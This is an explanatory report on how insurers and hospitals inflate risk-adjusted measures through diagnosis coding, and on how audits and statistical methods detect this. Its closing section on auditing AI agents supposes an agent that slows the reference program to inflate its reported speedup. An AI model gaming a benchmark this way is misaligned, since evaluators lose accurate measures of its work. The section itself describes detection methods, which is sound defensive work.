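Coding intensity varies widely around the national average. In *Coding Intensity Variation in Medicare Advantage*, Curto, Politzer and colleagues (2025) estimated it separately for each insurer's contracts, allowing for differences in members' health. In 2014 data, it averaged 8.4 percent overall and ranged from 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers. Plans owned by doctors or hospitals again coded more intensively.

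The flat correction takes the same percentage from every private plan. In 2024, 16 percent of private-plan members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the correction, so Medicare deducted more than those plans had added. Eight organisations coded more than 20 percent above the level in traditional Medicare. MedPAC points out that insurers with high coding intensity can use the extra money to offer better benefits and attract members from other insurers. The correction therefore leaves an insurer that codes lightly at a disadvantage, even if it provides better care at the same cost.

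Kronick and colleagues (2025), in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*, estimated how much each of 193 insurers gained. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra payments*, they compared private plans with traditional Medicare on how often diagnoses persisted from one year to the next and how often new ones appeared. A chronic condition stops counting towards payment if nobody records it again. If doctors in traditional Medicare re-record a condition for 70 of 100 patients and a plan's doctors do so for 90, the plan's members will look sicker even if every entry is true.

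The study found that differential coding raised private-plan risk scores by 0.19 in 2021 and brought insurers an extra $33 billion. UnitedHealth Group, the largest beneficiary, received 42 percent of this, or nearly $14 billion, according to AJMC (2025). The 0.19 increase looks larger than MedPAC's 10.8 to 13.2 percent for the same year, which again suggests that estimates depend heavily on the method. The ranking of insurers may be more reliable than the total, since an error that affects all insurers equally would not change their ranking.

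Kaiser Permanente's scores were below the industry average in that study, although it runs its own hospitals and works closely with its doctors. This integration makes intensive coding easier, but integrated insurers don't necessarily code more intensively.

### Which diagnoses insurers add

KFF describes chart reviews as the primary contributor to higher coding intensity and finds that they raised the payment for one in six private-plan members. In 2022, a third of the diagnoses that insurers added this way were not linked to any recorded visit. Among those that increased payment, vascular disease was one of the most common.

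A disease of the blood vessels can be present without symptoms or treatment, so a doctor in traditional Medicare may have no reason to put it on a bill. Morbid obesity, which insurers also record more often than these doctors do, may be obvious without being the reason for a visit. An insurer can add diagnoses of conditions like these without inventing any. The new formula counts far fewer vascular diagnoses towards payment.

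### How much of the extra coding is false

These comparisons don't measure how many of the extra diagnoses are false. Suppose 100 members of a plan have diabetes and doctors in traditional Medicare would have recorded 80 of them. If the plan reports 100 cases, it may have found the other 20, or it may have missed them and reported 20 people who don't have the disease. The average risk score and the estimate of coding intensity are the same either way. MedPAC lists more complete records and fraudulent data among the causes of coding intensity, and says the available data often can't distinguish them.

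An insurer's overall coding intensity is also a poor guide to whether its individual entries are accurate. Kaiser Permanente coded less intensely than the industry average in 2021, yet its affiliates settled Justice Department allegations about added diagnoses. An insurer with very high scores might, in principle, have an accurate record for every patient.

Sometimes even a perfect examination wouldn't settle whether a recorded diagnosis is correct. Geruso and Layton give the example of a patient whose blood sugar moves above and below the diabetes threshold during the year. Medical associations also revise these thresholds, so a diagnosis that is correct under one year's threshold may be wrong under the next year's.

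Extra diagnoses lead to overpayment even when they are true, so the share that is false matters less for setting payments than for deciding penalties. An insurer that recorded real illnesses has broken no rule. Telling true diagnoses from false ones requires comparing them with individual patients' medical records.

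## Risk-adjusted hospital report cards

Unlike an insurer's risk score, which contains only covariates, a hospital's adjusted death rate also contains an outcome, as an AI agent's speedup does. Researchers have tried to separate changes in outcomes from changes in covariates in studies of New York heart surgery, Medicare's readmission penalties and English hospital death rates.

### Splitting an improvement into outcomes and covariates

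Suppose a hospital has 40 deaths in a year when 40 were expected. The next year it treats the same number of patients and has 36 deaths, with 45 expected. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

With expected deaths held at 40, the fall in deaths alone would have brought the ratio to 0.9, which is half of the improvement. But if the analyst changes the covariates first, 40 deaths against 45 expected gives 0.89, and the covariates seem to account for slightly more than half. Treating the changes as factors avoids this dependence on the order:

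change in ratio = change in deaths ÷ change in expected deaths

0.8 = 0.9 ÷ 1.125

The logarithms of the factors add up, and on that scale deaths account for 47 percent of the improvement and covariates for 53 percent.

The covariate part may still be real, because the second year's patients may have been sicker. To check, the analyst can recalculate expected deaths as if staff had kept to the first year's recording rules. If the result is 42 expected deaths, the factor of 1.125 splits into 1.05 for sicker patients (22 percent of the improvement) and 1.07 for new recording (31 percent). This split is correct only if applying the old rules holds recording constant. If staff also recorded more within those rules, some of the 22 percent is also due to recording.

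### New York's heart surgery reports

In 1990, New York's health department published each hospital's 1989 death rate for bypass surgery, as Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996) recount in *M.D.'S DESCRIBE CONCERNS ABOUT PUBLIC RELEASE OF OUTCOME STATISTICS*. By 1992 the adjusted death rate had fallen by 41 percent, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, calls this result one of the most influential in the field. The unadjusted rate fell by only 21 percent, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent. These figures imply that the expected death rate rose by 34 percent, and that changes in the covariates account for 56 percent of the improvement in the adjusted rate, measured on a logarithmic scale.

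In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, Green and Wintfeld (1995) compared how often hospitals reported each risk factor to the state before and after publication of the report cards began. Between 1989 and 1991, the share of patients with recorded heart failure rose from under 2 percent to over 7 percent, and the share with recorded chronic lung disease rose from about 7 percent to about 17 percent. They attributed roughly 40 percent of the fall in risk-adjusted mortality to increased reporting of risk factors.

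Patients' health could hardly have worsened that much in two years. Dranove and colleagues measured illness by patients' hospital spending in the year before surgery, which did not depend on the surgeons' reports. By that measure, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to patients in other states.

This doesn't show that the new entries were false, because staff may have left boxes blank in 1989, when little depended on them, and filled them in properly once the state began publishing results. In that case the hospitals weren't dishonest, but the fall in the adjusted death rate would still be misleading. The missing risk factors would have made expected deaths too low in 1989 and the adjusted death rate too high, so part of the later fall would have come from more complete records.

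Some of the improvement was probably real. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* summarises a study in which unadjusted mortality after bypass surgery among patients aged 65 and over fell by 33 percent in New York, compared with 19 percent nationally. Hospitals can't lower an unadjusted rate by changing how they record risk factors, but they can lower it by avoiding high-risk patients. Critics cited in *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* claimed that New York surgeons were routinely transferring such patients to hospitals in other states.

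### Medicare's penalties for readmissions

In March 2010, Congress created a programme that cuts Medicare payments to hospitals if too many of their patients return within 30 days. The penalties began in October 2012 and initially covered patients with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty was 1 percent of a hospital's Medicare payments at first and 3 percent from 2015. Ody and Cutler (2019) report in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* that an early study found adjusted readmission rates for these conditions fell from 21.5 percent in 2007 to 17.8 percent in 2015.

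Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) attributed 63 percent of the reduction in readmissions to changes in how hospitals coded diagnoses. They studied 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014, at 3,259 hospitals that faced penalties and 1,115 that did not. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that the number of secondary diagnoses, those other than the main reason for admission, rose by 39 percent at hospitals facing penalties and 20 percent at the others. The researchers could not tell whether hospitals were gaming the formula or treating sicker patients. One of them, Andrew Ryan, added that hospitals might have recorded too few diagnoses before the programme rather than too many afterwards.

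In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) traced an increase in recorded diagnoses to a change in Medicare's electronic claim form. The form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses until a new version, which most hospitals adopted in January 2011, allowed 25. In November 2010, 81 percent of admissions carried nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, only 15 percent did, and 70 percent carried eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer barely changed, as one would expect if hospitals were simply adding diagnoses that had not fitted before.

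To measure the effect, Ody and colleagues calculated each month's adjusted rate twice:

adjusted rate = average rate over the whole period × (actual rate that month ÷ predicted rate that month)

One version predicted readmissions from every diagnosis on patients' claims from the previous year, and the other used only the first nine on each claim. The two versions matched until December 2010 and then diverged. Between April 2010 and September 2012, the adjusted rate fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster than its earlier trend with all the diagnoses, but only 0.54 points faster with the first nine. The new form therefore produced 48 percent of the apparent improvement. Over the 30 months, the extra fall was 2.6 points with all the diagnoses and 1.35 with the first nine.

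The choice of the first nine matters. Ody and Cutler describe how Tsugawa and colleagues tested three ways to make records comparable across the change. Counting all the new diagnoses made patients look sicker, while picking eight at random made them look healthier. Taking the first eight worked best, because hospitals tend to list first the conditions that best predict readmission.

Ody and colleagues doubt that gaming explains the jump. The penalty formula ignores many diagnoses that appear only during the admission being judged, so to game it, a hospital would have had to code more heavily during patients' earlier care. They also suggest that risk scores rose most where penalties applied because those patients had more diagnoses to begin with, so the old limit had cut off more of their records. This could produce the gap between 39 and 20 percent even if hospitals did not respond to the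 penalties.

### Did the extra diagnoses describe real illness?

*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) looked for a sudden change in January 2011 across 48 million discharges from 2,850 hospitals. The number of recorded conditions per patient jumped by 18.4 percent, but patients' average age did not. The increase was 17.7 percent for conditions covered by the penalties and 17.9 percent for all others, so hospitals don't seem to have used the new space for diagnoses selectively.

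Another result in the same study does suggest that hospitals responded to the penalties. From 2011, hospitals could earn federal payments for using electronic health records. After they qualified, they recorded 0.195 more conditions per patient with a penalised diagnosis, but slightly fewer for other patients. Sukul and colleagues suggest that the penalties gave hospitals a reason to record more conditions and the new software gave them a way to do it. However, the study counts only diagnoses on the discharge claim, whereas the penalty formula uses the previous year's claims.

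If the added diagnoses described real illness, they should also have improved predictions of who would be readmitted. Sukul and colleagues measured this with the C statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who was readmitted than to one who was not. Adding recorded conditions to the model raised the C statistic by 3.8 percentage points before 2011, from 60.9 to 64.7 percent, and by 4.7 points afterwards. Sukul and colleagues call the gain minimal and conclude that coding probably changed more than health did. But the recorded conditions' contribution grew by almost a quarter, which suggests that at least some of the new entries contained real information that the old form had left out.

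Khera, Altaf and colleagues (2019), in *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment*, dispute that the new form had much effect on the official measure. Medicare's formula takes diagnoses from hospitals' inpatient claims, their outpatient claims and doctors' own bills, but Ody and colleagues had not used the doctors' bills. Khera and colleagues used all three sources for 4.8 million hospital stays and found that predicted readmission risk did not rise significantly when the form expanded, whether they counted nine inpatient diagnoses or all of them. When they used inpatient claims alone, counting all the diagnoses did raise predicted risk. Presumably, conditions that didn't fit on the hospital's form had often already appeared on a doctor's bill.

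Some of Khera's co-authors had helped design the official measures, and they write that they included several sources partly to make gaming harder. Their test can also mainly detect a jump when the form changed, although a risk score based on a year of claims would reflect the new diagnoses gradually. Still, the result limits what the earlier estimates can show. The 48 percent figure applies to adjusted rates calculated without doctors' bills, and the effect on the official measure was probably smaller.

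### How much did readmissions really fall?

Unadjusted rates avoid the coding problem. MedPAC found that the unadjusted readmission rate across all conditions fell from 16.7 percent in 2010 to 15.6 percent in 2016. It had first reported 15.0 percent for 2016, but that calculation left out patients who returned after the fiscal year ended. For the penalised conditions, unadjusted rates were fairly stable after 2014, while adjusted rates kept falling.

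MedPAC attributes the difference partly to coding and partly to patients being sicker. Between 2010 and 2017, admissions per person fell by 9 percent for heart failure and 22 percent for pneumonia, which suggests that doctors were treating more of the milder cases outside hospital. The share of heart failure patients who went home without home health care fell from 49.1 to 45.1 percent. Neither figure depends on how many secondary diagnoses a hospital records. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because hospitals trying to avoid readmissions might arrange more home care even if their patients are no sicker.

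It is also uncertain how much of the real fall the penalties caused. MedPAC (2018) found that unadjusted rates fell faster for penalised conditions than for others. But the penalised conditions started with higher rates, so the same percentage reduction lowered them by more points. A 10 percent reduction takes 2 points off a rate of 20 percent but only 1 point off a rate of 10 percent. When Ody and colleagues compared percentage changes, the penalised conditions and hospitals had not improved significantly more than the others. They concluded that the programme had either no effect or a system-wide effect about half as large as earlier estimates.

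Comparing penalised with unpenalised hospitals can also overstate the effect of penalties. Medicare penalises hospitals after bad years, which are partly bad luck, so some improvement would be expected anyway. Ody and Cutler describe how Joshi and colleagues applied a pretend penalty to data from three years before the real programme. Hospitals with high readmission rates appeared to respond to that too. Joshi and colleagues estimated that this effect explained 74 to 86 percent of the additional improvement at penalised hospitals, leaving a difference of about 0.35 percentage points. Gupta used a different method to avoid this problem and found a reduction of about 1 percentage point in readmissions, as well as lower mortality. Ody and Cutler conclude that the penalties probably had a small but real benefit, which fits the evidence better than the original estimates or no effect.

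### Palliative care in English death rates

*Risk-Adjusted Mortality* describes a way to rank recorded conditions by how strongly they are associated with a higher predicted risk of death at a particular hospital. A hospital that wants to raise its expected deaths could use the ranking to find the diagnoses that matter most. Two risk-adjustment systems shared 18 of their top 25 conditions. *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* suggests teaching doctors to identify and document such conditions, and mentions revenue and reputation as reasons.

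In England, one influential entry was the code for palliative care, which relieves symptoms in patients who are often close to death. The company Dr Foster published the hospital standardised mortality ratio, which is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, multiplied by 100. The ratio included the code as a risk factor because people admitted at the end of life are likely to die however good the hospital is. Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths and 100 expected deaths. If 50 of its patients each have a predicted risk of 20 percent, together they contribute 10 expected deaths. If the code raises their risk to 60 percent, they contribute 30, so the hospital's expected deaths rise to 120 and its ratio falls to 83.

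Critics suspected that some hospitals had begun using the code more widely to lower their ratios. Another possibility was that these hospitals had previously failed to record palliative care that patients were receiving, which made them look worse than they were. Each explanation may be true of different hospitals, and a rise in the code's use is consistent with both.

Even accurate use of the code can distort the ratio, because palliative care can begin after admission. If poor treatment leaves a patient dying and staff then call in the palliative care team, the code is correct, but adjusting for it excuses the hospital for a death that should count against it. A surgeon's report of lung disease that a patient had before an operation doesn't have this problem, because the operation can't have caused the disease.

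In 2011 the National Health Service introduced another measure, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, which makes no adjustment for palliative care. The service publishes figures on the use of the palliative care code separately, so readers can take them into account. A hospital cannot improve this score by using the code, but one that admits many people at the end of life will look worse than it should.

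Changes to hospital records can make a hospital look worse. England also has a system that alerts hospitals to unusually high death rates for particular conditions. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that most of the organisations running the hospitals changed some of their data after alerts about heart attacks or sepsis. These corrections lowered both observed and expected deaths but raised the relative risk of death by 1 to 5 percent. Mortality still fell substantially about nine months after an alert. The unadjusted rate fell more than the adjusted one, the opposite of what happened in New York.

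## Audits and statistical detection

CMS checks the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers submit against patients' medical records in a programme called Risk Adjustment Data Validation, or RADV.

### How a record audit works

CMS audits one contract at a time. A contract is an agreement with an insurer and may cover several plans. CMS samples members and lists the diagnoses that raised its payments for them. The insurer submits medical records to support each diagnosis, and trained coders decide whether they do. In May 2025, CMS announced that it would sample 35 to 200 members per contract and accept up to two records per diagnosis instead of five, according to RISE's *CMS update*. It later revised its audit strategy after complaints about the workload and timing.

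The auditors then recalculate each member's payment using only the supported diagnoses. The error is the difference between the actual payment and the recalculated one. CMS can ask the insurer to repay only the errors in the sample, or it can extrapolate them to the whole contract:

estimated overpayment = average error per sampled member × members in the contract

Suppose a contract has 20,000 members and auditors sample 200. They find that 30 members each have one unsupported diagnosis worth $3,000. The errors total $90,000, or $450 per sampled member, so the estimated overpayment for the whole contract is $9 million. Without extrapolation, the insurer repays only $90,000, which is 1 percent of the estimate because the auditors sampled 1 percent of the members.

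The estimate is uncertain because another sample of 200 would contain a different number of errors. In this example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about $6 million to $12 million. An auditor who wants to be nearly sure of not collecting too much can ask for $6 million.

One audit of a Humana contract shows both forms of recovery. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Health and Human Services, which audits insurers separately from CMS, examined payments for 2017 and 2018. *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes That Humana Health Plan* (2024) reports that the records did not support the diagnosis in 202 of 240 sampled cases, resulting in overpayments of $497,225. From this sample, OIG estimated that Humana had been overpaid by at least $13.1 million for the two years.

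Federal rules allowed OIG to seek an extrapolated refund only for 2018. For 2017, it recommended a refund of $274,151, the amount found in the sample. The sampled errors for 2018 were smaller, about $223,000, but extrapolation raised the recommended refund to $6.5 million, 29 times as much. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes That HumanaChoice (Contract H6609)*, which covered another Humana contract, estimated an overpayment of $27.3 million and recommended a refund, without extrapolation, of $480,295.

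OIG's more recent estimates are larger. In September 2026 it published audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin that found almost $180 million in overpayments for 2020 and 2021 (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). HumanaChoice accounted for $131 million of this (Chastain, 2026, *HHS OIG*), and the UnitedHealthcare plan for at least $46.9 million (Cathell, 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*). OIG only recommends refunds, and CMS makes the final decision.

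### Random and targeted samples

HHS OIG chose the 240 cases in the 2024 audit at random from eight groups of diagnoses that it already considered likely to be wrong, so they were not typical of Humana's diagnoses. It did the same in an audit of a Humana contract in Louisiana, published in December 2025, and found that records did not support 218 of 240 cases. Many of the errors were past illnesses in doctors' notes that the insurer had reported as current, according to Becker's *Humana received $10.5M in Medicare Advantage overpayments, OIG audit finds*. The diagnoses included acute stroke and heart attack, where this mistake is easy to make and easy for an auditor to recognise.

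The error rates of 84 and 91 percent therefore apply only to the high-risk groups. Suppose an insurer submits 50,000 diagnoses, including 1,000 in high-risk groups. If 85 percent of the high-risk diagnoses and 2 percent of the others are unsupported, the overall error rate is 3.7 percent. An auditor would find about 170 errors in a sample of 200 high-risk diagnoses, compared with about seven in a random sample of 200 from the full set. Auditing only the high-risk groups recovers more money per record checked, but it misses more than half of the insurer's unsupported diagnoses.

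Auditing a random sample of members gives an estimate for the whole contract and can also reveal underpayments. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Audits reveal overcharges to Medicare plans*, 90 of CMS's earlier audits found that insurers had received $22.5 million too much for some patients and $10.5 million too little for others. Of the 15 audits of UnitedHealthcare plans, eight found a net overpayment and seven a net underpayment. Errors in both directions suggest that some were careless, since an insurer that wanted only to raise its payments wouldn't leave out diagnoses that increase them.

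### The legal status of extrapolation

CMS adopted a rule in February 2023 that would have let it extrapolate audit results for payment years from 2018 onwards. On 25 September 2025, a federal district court in Texas struck down the rule in a case brought by Humana. The court found a procedural fault. According to Midpage's *Humana Inc. v. Becerra* (2025), the final rule was not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one. CMS had justified its proposal with a statistical study and then adopted the rule for different reasons, so insurers had no proper chance to comment on those reasons.

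The court sent the rule back to CMS without deciding whether this form of extrapolation is lawful. According to the actuarial firm Milliman, audits revert to the 2012 standard, under which CMS could extrapolate but had promised to subtract an offset. The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that some insurers had already repaid extrapolated amounts under the rule.

Healthcare Dive reported that the government appealed. Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al* lists the case in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, where *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (Collins, Chandler and Kulkarni, 2026) supported the government in March 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, so the 2023 rule is not in force.

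On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed audit changes that it estimates could recover about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The proposal is open for comment until 19 January 2027. The estimate almost certainly assumes extrapolation. Without it, even if CMS sampled 200 members in each of 1,000 contracts, it would have to recover an average of $45,000 per sampled member, several times what Medicare pays for a typical member in a year.

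### The insurers' objections

The insurers' main objection is that CMS calculates payment rates from traditional Medicare diagnoses, which nobody has audited in the same way. Suppose diabetes adds $3,000 a year to a patient's costs, but 10 of every 100 diabetes diagnoses in traditional Medicare are false and those patients cost nothing extra. The average extra cost per recorded diagnosis is then $2,700, and CMS sets the payment at that amount.

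An insurer with the same error rate reports 100 cases, of which 90 are true. It receives $270,000, which is what its 90 diabetic members cost. If an audit removes the ten false cases, the insurer receives $243,000 for the same 90 patients and is underpaid by $27,000. In 2012, CMS promised an offset, the fee-for-service adjuster, to prevent this underpayment.

The argument protects an insurer only up to the error rate in traditional Medicare. If the insurer reports 30 false cases along with the 90 true ones, it receives $324,000 and is overpaid by $54,000. Auditors would collect $81,000 without the offset and the correct $54,000 with it.

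The objection is therefore sound in principle, but the size of the offset depends on how many false diagnoses there are in traditional Medicare. CMS said in 2018 that a study had found no effect on payments. Insurers submitted analyses criticising the study, and CMS abandoned it in the final rule, according to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025).

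Insurers also object to applying the rule to past years. The court agreed that they had relied on the 2012 policy between 2018 and 2023 and might face "enormous unforeseen costs", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*. Other disputes concern individual diagnoses and sampling methods. In the 2024 audit, Humana contested 33 of the 206 errors in OIG's draft, and OIG withdrew four errors after reviewing Humana's comments. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) describes similar disagreements over the Louisiana audit.

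### When an audit deters manipulation

An audit can recover money without discouraging manipulation. Let g be what an insurer gains from a false diagnosis, p the chance that it has to give the money back, and L everything it then loses, including the repayment. An insurer that cares only about money will leave out the false diagnosis if:

p × L > g

If the insurer only has to repay what it gained, L equals g and the condition becomes p > 1, which is impossible. The insurer keeps the money if nobody finds the error, and otherwise ends up no worse off than an honest insurer.

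Suppose a false diagnosis earns an insurer $2,000. InsuranceNewsNet reports that CMS audited about 30 of 1,000 contracts a year, or 3 percent. If the auditors sample 1 percent of members and don't extrapolate, the chance of repayment is 0.03 percent and the expected repayment is 60 cents. Extrapolation raises the expected repayment to $60, because the estimate then covers every false diagnosis in an audited contract, including those outside the sample. To deter the insurer, its total loss if audited would still have to exceed $66,667, or 33 times the gain.

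If CMS audited every contract every year and extrapolated, the expected repayment would rise to $2,000 and the insurer would break even. The insurer would still profit if CMS collected only the lower end of the estimated range, or collected late without charging interest. CMS began auditing payments for 2018 in November 2024, according to Mintz. At an interest rate of 5 percent, each dollar repaid six years later costs the insurer about 75 cents.

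Repayment alone reduces manipulation somewhat if each additional false diagnosis is harder to produce than the last. In the model with a quadratic manipulation cost, the insurer keeps a fraction 1 − p of its gain on average, so its optimal amount of manipulation falls from t ÷ h to (1 − p) × t ÷ h. A 3 percent chance of repayment therefore reduces manipulation by 3 percent.

Larger sanctions have come from outside the record audits. In August 2026, the Florida medical group The Villages Health agreed to a $542 million settlement. Parduhn (2026) reports in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare* that the Justice Department said the group had fabricated diagnosis codes for its Medicare Advantage patients from 2020 to 2024. But Chang and colleagues describe penalties for upcoding as rare, and even repayment can be slow. A 2021 OIG audit concluded that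 a Humana plan had improperly collected nearly $200 million. Officials had recovered none of it when Kentucky Health News published *Federal audits reveal widespread overcharges, other errors in Medicare Advantage plans*.

### What a record check misses

A record audit checks whether a doctor has written a diagnosis in the patient's chart. The auditors don't examine the patient, so a false diagnosis will pass if an insurer has persuaded a doctor to record it properly.

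The check also passes true diagnoses that an insurer recorded only because they increase its payments. UnitedHealth sends clinicians to members' homes through a service called HouseCalls, which critics have accused of generating diagnoses for this purpose. *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that, according to UnitedHealth, an external review found support in medical records for almost 97 percent of the diagnoses from these visits. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't show how many of these diagnoses a doctor in traditional Medicare would have recorded.

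No penalty for unsupported diagnoses can deter extra coding of supported ones, because the chance of detection is zero. CMS has to address that coding through the payment formula. CMS's estimate of $9 billion and MedPAC's estimate of $22 billion for coding in 2026 therefore measure different things. The $9 billion is what CMS hopes to collect for unsupported diagnoses, while MedPAC's figure also includes supported diagnoses and is net of the flat correction.

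### Ranking agents by estimated manipulation

Auditors can use their time better if they know which insurers are most likely to manipulate what they report. Chang and colleagues prove that an evaluator can rank insurers by this likelihood if it can estimate what each would have reported for the same patients. Reported rates alone are not enough to produce this ranking.

In their example of two insurers with deterrence parameters of 10 and 30, an insurer's gain equals the rate it reports, and its cost is the parameter multiplied by the square of the shift. The best shift is then 1 ÷ (2 × parameter), which is 5 percentage points for one insurer and about 1.7 for the other:

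| Patients | True rate | Reported by insurer with parameter 10 | Reported by insurer with parameter 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier group | 5% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Sicker group | 12% | 17% | 13.7% |

The insurer with the lower parameter reports more in both groups. But the evaluator sees only that insurer's figure for the healthier group and the other insurer's figure for the sicker group.

Chang and colleagues estimate the missing figures from the patients' characteristics. They fit a model that predicts whether an insurer will report a diagnosis for a patient with a given age, sex and medical history. They then predict what each of two insurers would report for the same patients, average the differences, and repeat this for every pair to rank the insurers.

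This ranking works only under strong assumptions. All insurers must face the same payment formula and have manipulation costs that differ only in the deterrence parameter. The data must include everything that affects both a patient's choice of insurer and their true health, and every kind of patient must have some chance of being with any insurer. Manipulation must also explain all the remaining differences between insurers; otherwise, an insurer whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would rank as a manipulator.

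The method worked well in simulated data that satisfied these assumptions. Each simulation had 20 agents with known deterrence parameters, and Chang and colleagues counted how many of the five worst manipulators an auditor would find with seven audits. When the agents' populations differed strongly, one version of the method found 86 percent of these manipulators on average. An anomaly detector, which looks for unusual data points, found 52 percent, and random audits would find 35 percent. Ranking agents by reported rates did worse than chance when the populations differed most. When all agents had similar populations, the anomaly detector did about as well as this version of the method.

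The test on real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues had no access to private insurers' claims, so they used data on 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and treated each US state as an agent. They ranked the states by how readily doctors seemed to diagnose diabetes, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, with the share of for-profit providers of outpatient physical and speech therapy. Its p-value was 0.036, but about five of the 104 comparisons would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The result is consistent with profit-seeking, but it's poor evidence that the method can find manipulators in practice.

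### Estimating the share of false diagnoses

*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the share of reported diagnoses that are false, which a ranking of agents doesn't show. The method relies on real diseases having consequences, such as a higher risk of death, that false entries in a record don't have. If many of an insurer's entries are false, the members recorded as sick will die less often than expected for people with those diagnoses.

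The evaluator needs data from a setting where nobody had a reason to misreport. From these it estimates how much the disease raises the risk of death for patients with given characteristics. It then compares this expected effect with the difference in the insurer's own data:

misreporting rate = (expected effect in patients with the diagnosis − observed difference) ÷ expected effect in patients without it

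Suppose the disease raises everyone's risk of death from 5 to 25 percent, so the expected effect is 20 percentage points. An insurer reports 100 cases, of which 70 are true. On average, 17.5 of the 70 and 1.5 of the other 30 will die, a death rate of 19 percent. Members without the diagnosis die at a rate of 5 percent, so the observed difference is 14 percentage points. The formula gives (20 − 14) ÷ 20, or 30 percent, which is the true share of false diagnoses.

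Genuine change doesn't distort the estimate. If the insurer prevents some cases of the disease, it will have fewer to report, but the remaining cases will still have a death rate of 25 percent. Simply comparing how often insurers report the disease would not separate genuine change from manipulation.

Zapzalka and colleagues tested their method for estimating the misreporting rate on simulated loan applications, in which people might lie about having a job. They took the applicants' age, sex, education and marital status from a real credit card dataset and simulated the rest. When the true misreporting rate was 20 percent, their estimates were correct on average, regardless of how many applicants had really found jobs. Another method was correct only when no applicants had really found jobs. An anomaly detector failed in every case because it couldn't distinguish false claims of having a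 job from true ones.

Estimates of the misreporting rate become unreliable when the covariate has little effect on the consequence, because the formula divides by the expected effect. If chance shifts the observed difference by 2 percentage points, the estimated rate is off by 10 points when the expected effect is 20 points, and by 40 when it is 5. Zapzalka and colleagues therefore recommend using the consequence that the covariate affects most.

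The researchers studied patients who had just switched from traditional Medicare to a private insurer. The patients' earlier diagnoses came from doctors with no incentive to exaggerate, so the researchers could use them to adjust for health before the switch. As a check, they included two conditions that don't affect payment, so insurers have no reason to misreport them. The estimated misreporting rates for these two conditions were not significantly different from zero, while the rates for two conditions that raise payment were significantly higher. One of the conditions that raise payment was malnutrition, which CMS later removed from the formula. For the other, two of five insurers had rates significantly above zero.

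This is better evidence than the ranking of states, but true diagnoses could produce the same pattern. The method assumes that a disease is equally dangerous in both sets of data. If an insurer searches for a condition and finds mild cases that traditional Medicare would have missed, a smaller share of its patients with that condition will die, and the formula will count some true diagnoses as false. The check with conditions that insurers aren't paid for doesn't rule this out, because insurers have no reason to search for them.

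Better care could also make the estimate too high. In the example, if the insurer had no false diagnoses but its treatment reduced the death rate among sick members from 25 to 19 percent, the estimated misreporting rate would still be 30 percent. The method also assumes that insurers report everyone who has the disease. If they miss some, the death rate among members without the diagnosis rises, the observed difference shrinks, and the estimate is again too high.

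A high estimate is a reason to check an insurer's records, but it doesn't prove fraud. Chang and colleagues recommend first running such statistical methods alongside existing audits without acting on the results.

### Auditing AI agents

An evaluator can often measure the covariate directly. Suppose an agent has submitted 200 programs, each with a speedup calculated from a reference program that ran on the agent's machine. After the agent has finished, the evaluator picks 20 tasks at random and times their reference programs again on a machine that the agent can't reach. If the reference programs typically took 1.3 times as long on the agent's machine, the evaluator can extrapolate to all 200 programs by dividing the agent's average speedup by 1.3.

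Random and targeted samples have the same advantages here as in Medicare. If the agent slowed the reference in only five of the 200 tasks, a random sample of 20 would have a 59 percent chance of missing all five. The evaluator should therefore also check tasks where the reference was unusually slow or the speedup unusually high. When a rerun takes milliseconds, the evaluator can rerun all 200 tasks and use the new times. Sampling is more useful when remeasurement is expensive, for example when human experts have to judge how difficult a task was.

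Comparing agents is also easier than comparing insurers. Chang and colleagues have to estimate what two insurers would have reported for the same patients, but an evaluator can give two agents the same tasks on the same type of machine. If the reference program takes 100 milliseconds alongside most agents' code and 130 milliseconds alongside one agent's, differences between tasks can't explain the gap. The evaluator should still repeat the test, and even if the gap is consistent, the agent's code may be causing it by accident.

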